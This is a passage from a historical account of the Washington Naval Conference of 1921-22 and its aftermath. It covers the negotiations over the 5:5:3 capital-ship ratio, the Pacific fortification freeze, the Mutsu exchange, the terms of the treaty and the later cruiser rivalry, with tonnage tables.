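That afternoon Balfour took the proposal on fortifications to Hughes, who disliked it. Hughes said that the American people would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over the defence of their own possessions. He distinguished between a base that another country might regard as offensive and fortifications built only for defence. He then suggested an alternative, which he had not yet shown to President Harding or his colleagues. If either country wanted to fortify an island in the Pacific, it would notify the other, which could then end the whole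 naval agreement. If Americans insisted on fortifying Guam, for instance, Japan would be free to build ships.

This would have spared Hughes from asking the Senate for a promise about American territory. Balfour pointed out that it would affect the other parties and make the treaty unstable. If the United States fortified Guam and Japan left, Britain would lose the limit on Japan's fleet through a decision it had no part in. The best he could say for the idea was that the planned Pacific agreement would probably bring the powers to a conference before the naval treaty ended. A right to resume the race would also have done little for Kato, because his government could not afford one and he needed something he could show the Japanese public straight away.

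### The meeting of 2 December

Kato, Hughes and Balfour met the next day. Part of the record appears in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department document from 1936, when American officials were deciding whether to renew the fortification clause. The memorandum reproduces extracts that one of the officials, Eugene Dooman, read to his colleagues from the conference's unpublished minutes.

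Kato said that Tokyo had worked out the 10:10:7 ratio some time ago and that the Japanese government and parliament supported it. He believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but he did not want to argue about technical points because he thought that would lead nowhere. He then asked the others how he could defend the concession at home if Japan gave way. If the Japanese public felt at all cheated, he said, it would cause resentment and spoil the good feeling between the two countries that a real settlement needed.

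He said the proposed Pacific agreement would be a great help. It would also help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications or naval bases at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii, since he had noticed that news of American fortifications on the Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. In return, Japan would leave several of its own islands unfortified, including Formosa and the Pescadores. Even then, he said, he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 per cent.

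Kato made almost no attempt to prove that Japan needed 70 per cent. He presented himself as a reasonable man with a difficult public and asked the other side to help him. Some of this was tactical. If Asada is right that Kato had made up his mind on 12 November, he had less doubt about the ratio itself than he showed. But the opposition was real, and it included his own chief naval adviser, who was trying to stop him.

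Hughes replied that the United States had made important concessions in its original plan and could not keep adding to them. It might consider the freeze on Pacific fortifications that Kato had requested, but only if Japan accepted the ratio and the new Pacific agreement, and all the parties to that agreement took on the same obligation. Hughes had thus dropped his idea of an escape clause within a day.

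Balfour then supported both men. He said that Britain had accepted 5:5:3 "not as an exact calculation of the needs of the three nations" but as a general rule that seemed fair. This defence of the ratio was more modest than Hughes's and more convincing, because the American method could have produced several different figures. Balfour added that a freeze on fortifications went naturally with a limit on ships. He thought that with the freeze and the Pacific agreement, Japan could accept 60 per cent and feel secure. Kato said he would have to consult his government.

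### The agreement that replaced the alliance

Talks on the Pacific agreement moved slowly at first. Sir Robert Borden, who represented Canada in the British delegation, had warned on 14 November that the American naval plan was "not accompanied by any proposal to avoid war". Balfour had already given Hughes a draft of a three-power agreement on 11 November, but Hughes did not discuss it with him for more than two weeks. Balfour could not get far with the Japanese either, because Shidehara Kijuro, the delegate responsible for political questions, was ill.

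Balfour wanted to reassure Japan that Britain was not abandoning it, so he proposed a clause that would let the two countries revive their alliance if the old dangers returned. Shidehara removed the clause because he expected the Americans to reject it. When Hughes saw the revised draft, he asked to restrict the agreement to islands, which would keep the disputes over China out of it, and to include France. Some American senators disliked Britain and distrusted any arrangement confined to the British and the Japanese.

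The four countries agreed on the text on 9 December. They promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to hold a joint conference if diplomacy failed to settle a dispute about them. If an outside power threatened the islands, they would consult one another. Japan was therefore giving up an ally for an agreement that required the four countries to talk but did not commit any of them to fight.

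Hughes also added a clause under which the Anglo-Japanese Alliance would end only when all four countries had ratified the treaty replacing it. Senators who wanted the alliance to end would therefore have to vote for the new treaty. Balfour called this "ingenious". Hughes had Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had led the opposition to the Versailles Treaty, announce the agreement to the conference on 10 December.

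### How Tokyo decided

The Japanese government was meanwhile treating the ratio as one part of this wider settlement. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, Warren replied to Hughes's telegram of 3 December after discussing the matter with Foreign Minister Uchida Yasuya. He had found Uchida still willing to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on Pacific and Far Eastern questions, including fortifications.

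Uchida had just told the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers, that the government had taken the question of the ratio from the naval experts and given it to the delegation to settle as part of the larger question. He said that the decision should rest on grounds "broader than mere percentages", and did not discuss whether Japan needed 60 or 70 per cent. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70. He argued mainly that Britain, the United States and France would necessarily stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. When some councillors asked about the alliance with Britain, he replied that it was no longer necessary now that Germany and Russia had ceased to be first-rank powers.

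The council approved this course and asked for another report once the agreements were more definite. Warren heard about the meeting from an informant, and Uchida had an obvious reason to seem agreeable to the Americans. But Kato's instructions a few days later confirmed the main point.

Kato had done much to bring this about. Hara Kei, the prime minister, had made him chief delegate because he thought no civilian could hold back the navy's demands. An assassin killed Hara on 4 November, before the conference opened, but Kato kept control of the naval talks. According to Asada, Kato sent his most secret telegrams directly to his deputy at the navy ministry in Tokyo, Ide Kenji, and allowed only one officer in Washington to handle them. Through Ide, he obtained the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the victor of Tsushima, whose support was hard for any naval officer to dismiss.

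Kato Kanji tried to bypass the elder Kato by ordering the delegation's telegraph officer to send his dissenting views to the Naval General Staff, but the ministry had already heard from the elder Kato and ignored them. When Kato Kanji complained of Anglo-American coercion, the elder Kato wired Tokyo that this was a fantasy. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, others saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned "war with America starts now". He spent much of the next decade campaigning against the treaty.

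The three countries probably could not have agreed if the experts had kept control of the question, since the American and Japanese naval staffs each needed a ratio that the other could not accept. The politicians could trade concessions on tonnage for an agreement on bases and a treaty of consultation. But Kato had overruled his experts without persuading them, and the settlement depended heavily on his personal authority.

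### What Hughes learned from Japanese telegrams

Hughes also had secret information about Japan's intentions. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a codebreaking office in New York for the State and War Departments, and his staff read Japanese diplomatic telegrams throughout the conference. Yardley revealed this in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*. He considered Tokyo's telegram of 28 November to its delegation the most important his office ever solved.

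The Japanese government instructed its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and particularly with the United States. If they could not get 10:7, they should try for 10:6.5. If that also failed, they could accept 10:6, but they should then seek a guarantee that the powers would reduce their Pacific defences or at least leave them as they were. The government also mentioned a fourth position, presumably 10:6 with no guarantee, which the delegates were to avoid if possible.

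Historians have generally been more cautious about the telegram's value to Hughes than Yardley, who thought it had given Hughes a decisive advantage, and the many popular accounts that repeat his view. The dates support the historians. Hughes could not have read the telegram before 28 November, and he probably saw it later, because Yardley's staff had to decode it, translate it and send it from New York. By then his position was public and firm. Soon after 17 November, in the U.S. State Department telegram to Warren, he had called the 10:6 ratio essential. He made his threat of a public session to Balfour on the same day that Tokyo sent the instructions.

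The secret also lost most of its value within days. On 1 December Kato told Balfour that he could accept 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifications, and on 2 December he told Hughes much the same, without first asking for 65. Uchida soon told the American ambassador that he would yield on the ratio. The telegram may have reassured Hughes during the deadlock, since it showed that Japan would compromise rather than leave the conference. But Hughes did not exploit it fully. He granted the freeze, when he could have held out to see whether Japan would accept 60 per cent without one. In Asada's account, Kato had decided to accept the American plan before Tokyo sent the telegram. If so, the codebreakers could have changed little except how long the argument lasted.

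### The Mutsu exchange

By 12 December Kato had instructions allowing him to give up the claim to 70 per cent if the others agreed to freeze Pacific fortifications and let Japan keep the Mutsu. In the British minutes that Capistrano cites, both are conditions of Japan's acceptance. The minutes are better evidence than the Australian Press Association's report, which said that Japan had accepted unconditionally and that Kato had merely added an earnest plea for the ship.

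Hughes had listed the Mutsu among the unfinished ships that Japan should scrap. Kato said on 2 December that her builders had practically completed her some months earlier, that she had steamed 500 miles under her own power, and that the navy had commissioned her two days before. But the Australian Press Association had reported on 19 November that Japanese newspapers were claiming she was already in commission. In either case she was a working ship by December, and Kato said that scrapping her would be very unwelcome to the Japanese public and most difficult for him to justify.

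The Americans objected that the Mutsu was too good a ship. Navy General Board, a naval history site that follows the minutes of the talks closely, explains that the delegates used the 1916 battle of Jutland as a dividing line because ships designed after it took account of its lessons. Hughes's plan had left each navy one recent ship: the Maryland for the United States, the Hood for Britain and the Nagato for Japan. Keeping the Mutsu, the Nagato's sister ship, would give Japan two. Hughes said the United States and Britain would then have to build new ships.

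On 13 December he proposed that the United States should finish two of its own new battleships, the Colorado and the Washington. He later replaced the Washington with the West Virginia because the navy had already spent more on her. Balfour said that Britain had nothing comparable. Its designers had planned the Hood before Jutland, and although they altered her afterwards, she was not a fully post-Jutland design. Balfour asked to build two of the new G3 battlecruisers and offered to scrap more old ships in return.

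Kato had no instructions on this, but he said he was willing to take the personal risk of agreeing. Navy General Board infers that he wanted the Mutsu as a counterweight to the American fleet and was not worried about the British one. He may simply have wanted to finish the negotiation. Hughes refused. By American figures, each G3 would have displaced about 43,000 tons, well above the 35,000-ton limit he had proposed for new ships, and this would have upset the balance between Britain and the United States.

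They continued the next day in two sessions. Balfour offered to scrap four King George V-class battleships in return for two G3s, although Britain had only three of that class left because a mine had sunk the fourth during the war. Hughes asked for the battlecruiser Tiger as well. Balfour eventually gave up the G3s and accepted two new ships of 35,000 tons each. Britain would scrap the three King George V ships and the Erin, a battleship built for the Ottoman navy. The final treaty listed the Thunderer instead of the Erin.

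The table sets out the exchange. The last two columns count each navy's most recent capital ships, with the Hood included for Britain.

| Power | Gains | Gives up in return | Recent ships under Hughes's plan | Recent ships after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia | Delaware and North Dakota | 1 | 3 |
| Britain | Two new ships of 35,000 tons | Four older battleships | 1 | 3 |
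| Japan | Mutsu | Settsu | 1 | 2 |

Japan kept the Mutsu but did not improve its position. Under Hughes's plan it would have matched each of the other navies in recent ships, but now it would have two and they would have three each. Its tonnage also stayed below 60 per cent of the American total. The treaty's lists give Japan 301,320 tons and the United States 525,850 once the two American ships were ready, a ratio of 57 per cent. In purely military terms, Japan would have done at least as well to scrap the Mutsu. But Kato's difficulty was with opinion at home, where the Mutsu was much more visible than two additional American ships on a list.

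The exchange also weakened the plan to stop building immediately. The three navies would have five new battleships between them, totaling about 169,000 tons, that Hughes had not intended to allow.

### The new ceilings

The additional ships did not fit under Hughes's original ceilings for replacement tonnage. With the Colorado and the West Virginia, the American fleet alone would have exceeded its ceiling by more than 25,000 tons. The delegates therefore raised all three ceilings by five per cent, to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, which left the ratio intact.

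The new ceilings were also more convenient because they allowed exactly fifteen ships of the maximum size, 35,000 tons, each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan. The old ceilings would have allowed 14.3 and 8.6, so no navy could have filled its quota with ships of that size. Although the ceilings rose by the same percentage, the American one rose by 25,000 tons and the Japanese by 15,000, which widened the gap between them from 200,000 tons to 210,000.

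Balfour disliked the higher limits because Britain would have to pay for them. He would normally have referred the question to London, but Hughes and Kato had settled their differences and the French and Italians were waiting. On 15 December he told Hughes and Kato that the new situation seemed to give him "the duty of coming to an immediate decision", and he accepted. Hughes read the agreement to a committee of all five naval powers the same day.

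On 5 December the French ambassador told Hughes that his delegation wanted to join the naval conversations, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). The French feared that the others would adopt some principle that would later weaken France's case. By the time France and Italy took part, the three largest navies had fixed the framework. The French resented being put level with Italy, but after two weeks of argument both countries accepted 1.75 on the scale that gave Britain and the United States 5.

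### Drafting the fortification clause

Kato had asked on 2 December for a freeze that included Hawaii. Under the agreement Hughes announced on 15 December, the powers would leave fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific as they were, including those at Hong Kong, but the freeze would not apply to Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand, the main islands of Japan or the coasts of the United States and Canada.

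The distinction Hughes drew on 1 December between offensive bases and defensive works probably helps to explain the change. Guam and Manila were within striking distance of Japan. Hawaii was more than 3,000 nautical miles away, and Americans regarded it as part of the defence of their own west coast. Exempting it also matched the exemption for Japan's main islands, so each country could still fortify territory close to home. Kato could give up Hawaii because he cared most about the Philippines and Guam. It was still a real concession, because the American war plan began by assembling the fleet at Hawaii.

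The three delegates had agreed on the principle of the freeze in a few days, but they needed six more weeks to agree on which islands it covered. Balfour's government thought he had accepted the Japanese plan too quickly. He introduced a map showing where the freeze would apply, to protect British and Australian interests in Singapore and the South Pacific. By mid-January the five powers had approved every other article of the draft treaty.

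On 10 January Balfour and Hughes urged the Japanese to accept the map, and Kato referred it to Tokyo. On 21 January he replied that his government had no technical objection to the area shown but could not accept the map for domestic political reasons. Balfour met him the next day, along with the British ambassador and the delegation's secretary, Maurice Hankey, to try to change his mind. Balfour complained to Lloyd George that Tokyo had the "mistaken idea" that the map was British and somehow harmful to Japan. But Tokyo was right that the map was British, since Balfour introduced it, according to Capistrano's account.

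Kato resolved the difficulty by stating the limits in words. Balfour amended his draft and showed it to Hughes on 23 January. They also extended the freeze to future naval bases and exempted commercial ports. The final clause listed the Japanese islands by name, including the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Loochoos, a longer list than Kato had offered on 2 December. For British possessions other than Hong Kong, it used the meridian of 110 degrees east. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could build a naval base there.

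American officials later disagreed about how much the United States had conceded. Dooman concluded from the minutes in 1936 that Japan had earnestly wanted the clause and that the United States had agreed to it largely as a concession. He had a reason to rate its value highly, because he was arguing against renewing it without getting something in return. Pell recorded that at the same meeting a general said the army considered the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral pointed out that the United States had held the islands for 38 years without fortifying them. Hughes may have given up a right to fortify that the United States would never have used.

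Tokyo accepted the wording on 30 January 1922, and the five powers signed the treaty a week later, on 6 February.

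## What each power gave up and what it kept

The naval treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, eighteen months after the signing, when the five governments deposited their ratifications in Washington. The official British print, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), is eighteen pages long, and more than half of it is lists, tables and definitions. The ratio 5:5:3 does not appear in it, but can be calculated from the tonnages in Article IV. Those tonnages describe fleets that the three largest navies would not have had until 1942.

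### How the treaty worked

The treaty let the United States keep eighteen capital ships, Britain twenty-two and Japan ten, and it named each one. The three governments had to dispose of all other capital ships, finished or unfinished, except the two American and two British ships that Hughes and Balfour had obtained in return for the Mutsu. A list of names is harder to evade than a tonnage limit, because other governments can easily find out whether the Texas or the Ise is still in service.

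Article IV limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. A navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and lay down the replacement after seventeen. But apart from the two new British ships, the three largest navies could not lay down any capital ship before November 1931.

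Navies could have evaded these rules by rebuilding their old ships, so the treaty limited rebuilding too. It let them add up to 3,000 tons of protection against torpedoes and bombs to each ship, such as a bulge along the hull to absorb an underwater explosion. The three largest navies could not thicken side armour or change the size or number of main guns, except that Britain could finish work it had already begun on the Renown.

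Before the treaty, each navy measured its ships' displacement in its own way. The treaty introduced a common measure, standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans, because they could build long-range ships without the extra fuel counting against their tonnage limits. The rule applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Existing ships kept the tonnage figures their own navies had given them, so the totals for the retained fleets are only roughly comparable.

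Scrapping had two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to disable each condemned ship by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and wireless, and either its engines or both its conning tower and side armour. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a gunnery target, and it could keep only one target ship at a time. When a navy later replaced a ship, the same periods ran from the completion of the new one. If the new ship was late, work on disabling the old one still had to begin within four years of the new ship being laid down, so a government could not keep the old ship in service indefinitely by delaying its replacement.

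The treaty kept Hughes's rule that governments must notify one another of replacement ships, and it required them to give each ship's weight and dimensions. It did not provide for inspections, and some governments later understated their ships' weight.

If a power thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security, it could call the others to a conference, but it needed their agreement to change the treaty. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider new technology. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations after giving notice. Salmond pointed out that the treaty limited only the weapons countries prepared in peacetime, and that in war they could fight with whatever they could build.

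The treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it on that date or later by giving two years' notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so a power that disliked the ratio could not leave while the others stayed bound.

### A ratio for 1942

The table shows how Japan's share would have changed. The first two rows use the totals printed in the treaty. The other rows follow the treaty's replacement tables year by year, counting each new ship at 35,000 tons and removing old ships as scheduled.

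| Date | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of American tonnage | Japan's share of British tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| After the permitted new ships | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| End of 1936, on the treaty's schedule | 496,200 | 469,700 | 296,320 | 59.7% | 63.1% |
| End of 1942, on the treaty's schedule | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

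Japan's tonnage as a percentage of America's would dip when the United States finished its two new ships and then recover. Its percentage of Britain's tonnage started much lower and would have risen above 60 per cent by 1936, because the British ships were older and due for retirement sooner. Britain started with 16 per cent more tonnage than the United States and would have been 5 per cent behind by the end of 1936. All three navies would have reached their ceilings only in 1942, six years after the earliest date the treaty could end. They never followed this schedule, because the three countries agreed in 1930 to postpone the replacement ships.

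There is some doubt about the unit of Japan's total. An online transcription of the American print, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), marks the Japanese list as metric tons, which would make Japan's total only about 296,600 tons of 2,240 pounds. The British print marks the French and Italian lists as metric but not the Japanese one, and it is probably right. The American version also gives three French battleships as 18,900 tons each, which does not match the printed French total, while the British figure of 18,890 does. The unit makes little practical difference, since Japan's share of American tonnage after the new ships would be 56.4 per cent if its list was metric and 57.3 per cent if it was not.

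### The ships they scrapped

The treaty's scrapping tables mix worn-out battleships, half-built hulls and ships that existed only on paper. Separating them shows more clearly what each navy lost. The ships afloat include two American and four British battleships that the navies could keep until the permitted new ships were ready.

| Power | Afloat | Under construction | Only ordered or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
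| United States | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Britain | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Japan | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Even the column for ships under construction overstates what Japan gave up, since two of its six ships were still only material in the yards. Salmond's totals of thirty American, twenty British and eighteen Japanese ships differ because he left out the British battleships due to be scrapped later and the four unbuilt battlecruisers. No obvious way of counting the ships in the treaty's tables produces his figure for Japan.

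In his 1922 article, reprinted by Teaching American History, the American naval officer also counted fifty-one old battleships, which made up more than half of the tonnage to be destroyed. He thought almost all of them were too old, too slow or too weakly armed to fight in a modern fleet. He wrote that some American naval authorities had wanted for several years to get rid of fifteen of the seventeen American ships because they thought the navy would be more efficient without them.

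He was right about the American ships, which were all more than ten years old. The other lists included famous old ships, such as the Dreadnought, which had made every earlier battleship obsolete in 1906, and the Mikasa, Admiral Togo's flagship at Tsushima. But he was less fair to Britain, because nine of its twenty-four ships were under ten years old, including the battlecruisers Lion and Princess Royal, which had fought at Jutland. Another, the New Zealand, had been a gift from that country's government, and Salmond reported that the Admiralty would send some relics from the ship there.

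The unfinished ships were the larger sacrifice, and most of them were American. By Hughes's figures, adjusted to exclude the ships that the final treaty spared, the United States gave up about 553,000 tons of new capital ships and Japan about 255,000. Britain gave up 172,000 tons that it had not started to build. Each power could convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, as the United States did with the Lexington and the Saratoga. The treaty also limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, again exactly 60 per cent of the British and American limit.

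### What the three largest powers conceded

If all three navies had finished the ships they had begun or ordered, the Americans would have led the British by 44 per cent in modern tonnage, and Japan would have had 53 per cent of American strength. The United States had the money and the shipyards to finish its ships. By signing, it gave up first place for equality with Britain and allowed Japan 60 per cent of American strength instead of 53.

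But Congress might not have paid for the ships. If it had cancelled all fifteen and Japan had finished its seven, Japan would have had more modern tonnage than the United States, 589,000 tons to 501,000. Japan's finances made that unlikely, but Congress was also unlikely to pay for everything the navy wanted. The size of the American concession depends on which of these outcomes one compares with the treaty. The United States probably could have built the larger fleet, but its politicians had shown little sign of wanting to.

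The United States also gave up the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines. This saved money and did not reduce the fleet, but American naval officers minded it more than anything else in the treaty.

Britain conceded equality to the United States after more than a century as the strongest naval power. Salmond thought that shares based on the need for naval defence would have given Britain a larger navy than the United States, while shares based on wealth would have given it a smaller one. Equality lay between the two and was favourable to a government that expected to fall behind. Erik Goldstein's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes an empire that had reached its greatest extent in 1919 and was already struggling with revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, defined British policy as "to keep what we have obtained". Britain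 also avoided paying for four battlecruisers, which Salmond estimated at about £10 million each, although it had to pay for two smaller ships instead.

Britain's second concession was its alliance with Japan, which ended under Article IV of the four-power agreement on the Pacific islands when the treaties took effect. Salmond wrote that the British government was reluctant to break a twenty-year bond and had hoped to merge it into something wider. According to the American naval critic, the British had come to Washington hoping for a three-way alliance with Japan and the United States, but they got only a promise of consultation.

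Losing its alliance with Japan made equality with the United States more dangerous for Britain than it looked. Jellicoe had wanted sixteen capital ships in the Pacific alone. Under the treaty Britain would have twenty for the whole world once its two new ships were ready, and fifteen by 1942. It no longer had an ally to guard its interests in East Asia, and it could not build a second fleet to do so. In a crisis there, the navy would have to send ships from Europe, leaving fewer to meet any threat at home.

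Japan gave up the sixteen ships of the eight-eight fleet and would have ten instead, later nine. It also gave up its claim to 70 per cent and lost its alliance with Britain. The British and American fleets together were now more than three and a half times the size of Japan's, and neither country had any duty to help it. During the conference, Japan signed a separate treaty with China, agreeing to withdraw its troops from Shantung and return the territory it had taken from Germany there in 1914.

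In exchange, Japan got a ceiling on an American fleet it could not match and relief from an unsustainable naval budget. It also got a freeze on American bases, which did more for its safety near home than the extra ten percentage points it had wanted would have done.

### The fortification clause and the balance in the western Pacific

Article XIX prohibited new naval bases and fortifications on the islands it covered, along with any improvement in their repair facilities or increase in their coast defences. Even a better dock at Manila would have broken the treaty. Salmond explained the purpose as keeping the "effective distance" between the three powers. A fleet with a new base partway between Hawaii and Japan would not have to operate as far from home.

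According to the American naval critic, Hawaii is 2,100 miles from San Francisco, Guam is 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii, and Manila is another 1,523 miles beyond Guam. Guam and the Philippines are both less than 1,400 miles from the main Japanese bases. He thought the American fleet could sail from Hawaii to Guam if it was sure of finding fuel there. He estimated that without a base at the other end, its useful range was about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, however many battleships it had.

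He concluded that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight of the start of a war, and that the United States would need about three years to fight its way back to a base in the region. If Guam's defences could hold off a battle fleet, the Americans could go there at once, refuel and cut off any Japanese force that had landed in the Philippines.

American officers used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles from its main base. This rule can be used to compare the value of a base with the value of the ratio. Suppose an American fleet of strength 10 meets the Japanese fleet near the Philippines. The American fleet would lose 48 per cent of its strength if it were based on Hawaii, 4,823 miles away, and 15 per cent if it were based on Guam. The Japanese fleet, 1,400 miles from home, would lose 14 per cent.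 The table gives the remaining strengths.

| American main base | American fleet of 10 | Japanese fleet of 6 | Japanese fleet of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Guam | 8.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

With the bases frozen, a ratio of 10:6 produces an even fight off the Philippines, though the exact equality is a coincidence of the crude rule used to estimate losses. If the losses compound, the Americans arrive from Hawaii with about 6.0 instead of 5.2 and have a modest advantage over a Japanese fleet of 6. Under either calculation, a full base on Guam adds far more to the American fleet (between 2.5 and 3.3) than raising Japan's ratio from 60 to 70 per cent adds to the Japanese one (less than 0.9). Kato Tomosaburo's decision to accept 60 per cent in exchange for the freeze on bases was therefore sensible.

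The clause also protected the Americans. A Japanese fleet of 6 that crossed more than 3,000 miles to attack Hawaii would arrive with the strength of about 4 and face an American fleet of 10 near its own base. Together, the ratio and the freeze made it hard for either navy to win a war in the other's waters.

### Two navies that both felt cheated

The American critic thought this result was unfair. He wrote that the arrangement meant "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East", while Japan remained overwhelmingly armed there. He believed the Japanese had come to Washington planning to freeze the American bases, and had argued over a ratio of 60 or 70 per cent to raise "a cloud of dust" that would hide this plan. He therefore considered the freeze a great Japanese victory.

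The critic's explanation does not fit the negotiations very well. Kato had openly made the freeze his condition by early December, and the Japanese navy had believed in a 70 per cent ratio for fourteen years, so the argument over the ratio was not a pretence. The critic's account of the military effect is much stronger. His conclusion was less bitter than the rest of the article. He called the region an experiment in relying on agreements, and he accepted that Japan's new freedom might lead it to adopt a new policy. If Japan did not, he could not see how the powers would keep the peace without giving up their responsibilities in East Asia.

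Time noted that the failure to fortify Guam still worried the navy's experts. The remark appeared in a report on speeches by Rear Admiral William Sims, a retired officer who was touring California to criticise American naval policy.

Japanese naval officers believed that they had lost, because their own calculations required 70 per cent. They could reasonably argue that the freeze did not make up for the missing ships. The 70 per cent figure dated from 1907, when the United States had no major base west of Hawaii, so the freeze only kept the conditions that Japanese planners had already assumed. It would also last only as long as the treaty. In a war, the United States could suspend its obligations and start building bases on any island it still held.

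The American navy compared the treaty with the bases it had hoped to build, and the Japanese navy compared it with the fleet it had hoped to have. Neither comparison was very realistic. Congress had not paid for a major base on Guam or in the Philippines in more than twenty years, and Japan could not have paid for a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one if the Americans had finished theirs. Compared with what each country would probably have had without a treaty, Japan did better in the western Pacific than its officers admitted, and the United States lost less there than its officers claimed.

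### France and Italy

Hughes offered France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The French delegation asked for ten new ships of 35,000 tons each, a total of 350,000 tons, which was twice the offer and more than Japan's ceiling. France had stopped building battleships during the war to supply its army, and its delegates did not see why that interruption should determine its naval rank.

Hughes bypassed them in mid-December by telegraphing Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, who had already gone home from the conference. Briand accepted the American figure for capital ships but refused to apply the same scale to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which France regarded as defensive. Italy was content with almost any figure as long as France had the same one.

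The American critic thought that Italy had done better than France. Spain and Portugal separate France's Atlantic coast from its Mediterranean one, so the French had to divide their fleet or send ships on a long voyage around the peninsula. Italy could concentrate its fleet more easily, which gave it an advantage in the Mediterranean at equal tonnage. This was serious for the French, who expected to bring troops across that sea from Africa if another war broke out in Europe.

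Histories usually put France and Italy at 1.75 each on the scale that gives Britain and the United States 5. That figure matches the original American proposal, which set the British and American ceilings at 500,000 tons. The delegates then raised the three largest ceilings by five per cent but left the French and Italian ones at 175,000 tons. In the final treaty, France and Italy therefore each had exactly a third of the British or American allowance, or 1.67 on that scale.

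In return, France, like Italy, could start building replacement ships in 1927, four years before the larger navies, and could divide its tonnage among ships of any size up to 35,000 tons. It could therefore have seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000. Both countries could also fit heavier guns and armour to their existing ships, unlike the three larger navies. Each could have 60,000 tons of aircraft carriers, which was 44 per cent of the British and American limit, compared with a third for capital ships.

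France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships when the treaty took effect, because the order to scrap applied only to the other three navies. Salmond explained that their fleets were already within the ratio, but the ten ships on the French list came to about 217,700 tons, well above the ceiling. The critic added that Briand had removed land armaments from the conference, which mattered more to France than any battleship. France kept its army free of limits while Germany's remained under strict limits.

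France's most important gain was the freedom to build smaller warships. Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When that failed, its delegates refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers needed to hunt submarines. Salmond recorded their reason, which was that Germany had kept only nine or ten submarines at a time near the British coast during the war, and Britain had needed about three thousand vessels to deal with them. Hughes's proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines therefore failed for all five powers. Of these ships, the treaty limited only the size of individual cruisers, to 10,000 tons with guns of no more than 8 inches.

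When France ratified the treaty in August 1923, it declared that the ratios for capital ships and aircraft carriers did not represent the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to any other kind of ship.

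## Rivalry in ships the ratio did not cover, 1922 to 1930

When France made that declaration, Britain, the United States and Japan were already competing in the ships it wanted to keep out of the ratio. Battleship building was largely suspended, but they could still build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they could pay for, and they competed mainly in cruisers. The three governments failed to agree on limits for these ships at Geneva in 1927 but did so in London in 1930, where Japan obtained an overall tonnage close to 70 per cent of the American total.

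### How the cruiser limit became the standard size

Hughes's proposed limits on smaller ships had failed at Washington because France wanted 90,000 tons of submarines, as much as he had offered Britain or the United States, and Britain therefore refused to limit the ships that hunted them. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, thinks that the United States could have resolved the dispute only by guaranteeing French security, which it would not do. In December 1921 Hughes took his General Board's advice and proposed instead to limit each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

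A cruiser was a fast, lightly armoured warship that scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. Most cruisers displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns before the war. The new limit was well above that, and just high enough for Britain's Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons, carried 7.5-inch guns and had been designed to counter German commerce raiders. The limit also suited the Americans, who had few bases in the Pacific and wanted cruisers that could steam 10,000 miles. In 1920, a year before the conference, an American admiral had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons.

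Once one navy built to the limit, the others had a strong reason to do the same. Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board told a House committee in 1928 that a cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance against one of equal size with 8-inch guns. In 1923 Japan went ahead with four 10,000-ton cruisers, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The General Board asked for sixteen. Congress authorised eight in December 1924 but at first voted no money for them.

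The table shows how many cruisers with 8-inch guns each navy had finished or was building on 22 April 1930, when the five powers signed the London Treaty.

| Navy | Finished | Under construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Japan | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| United States | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| France | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Italy | 2 | 3 | 5 |

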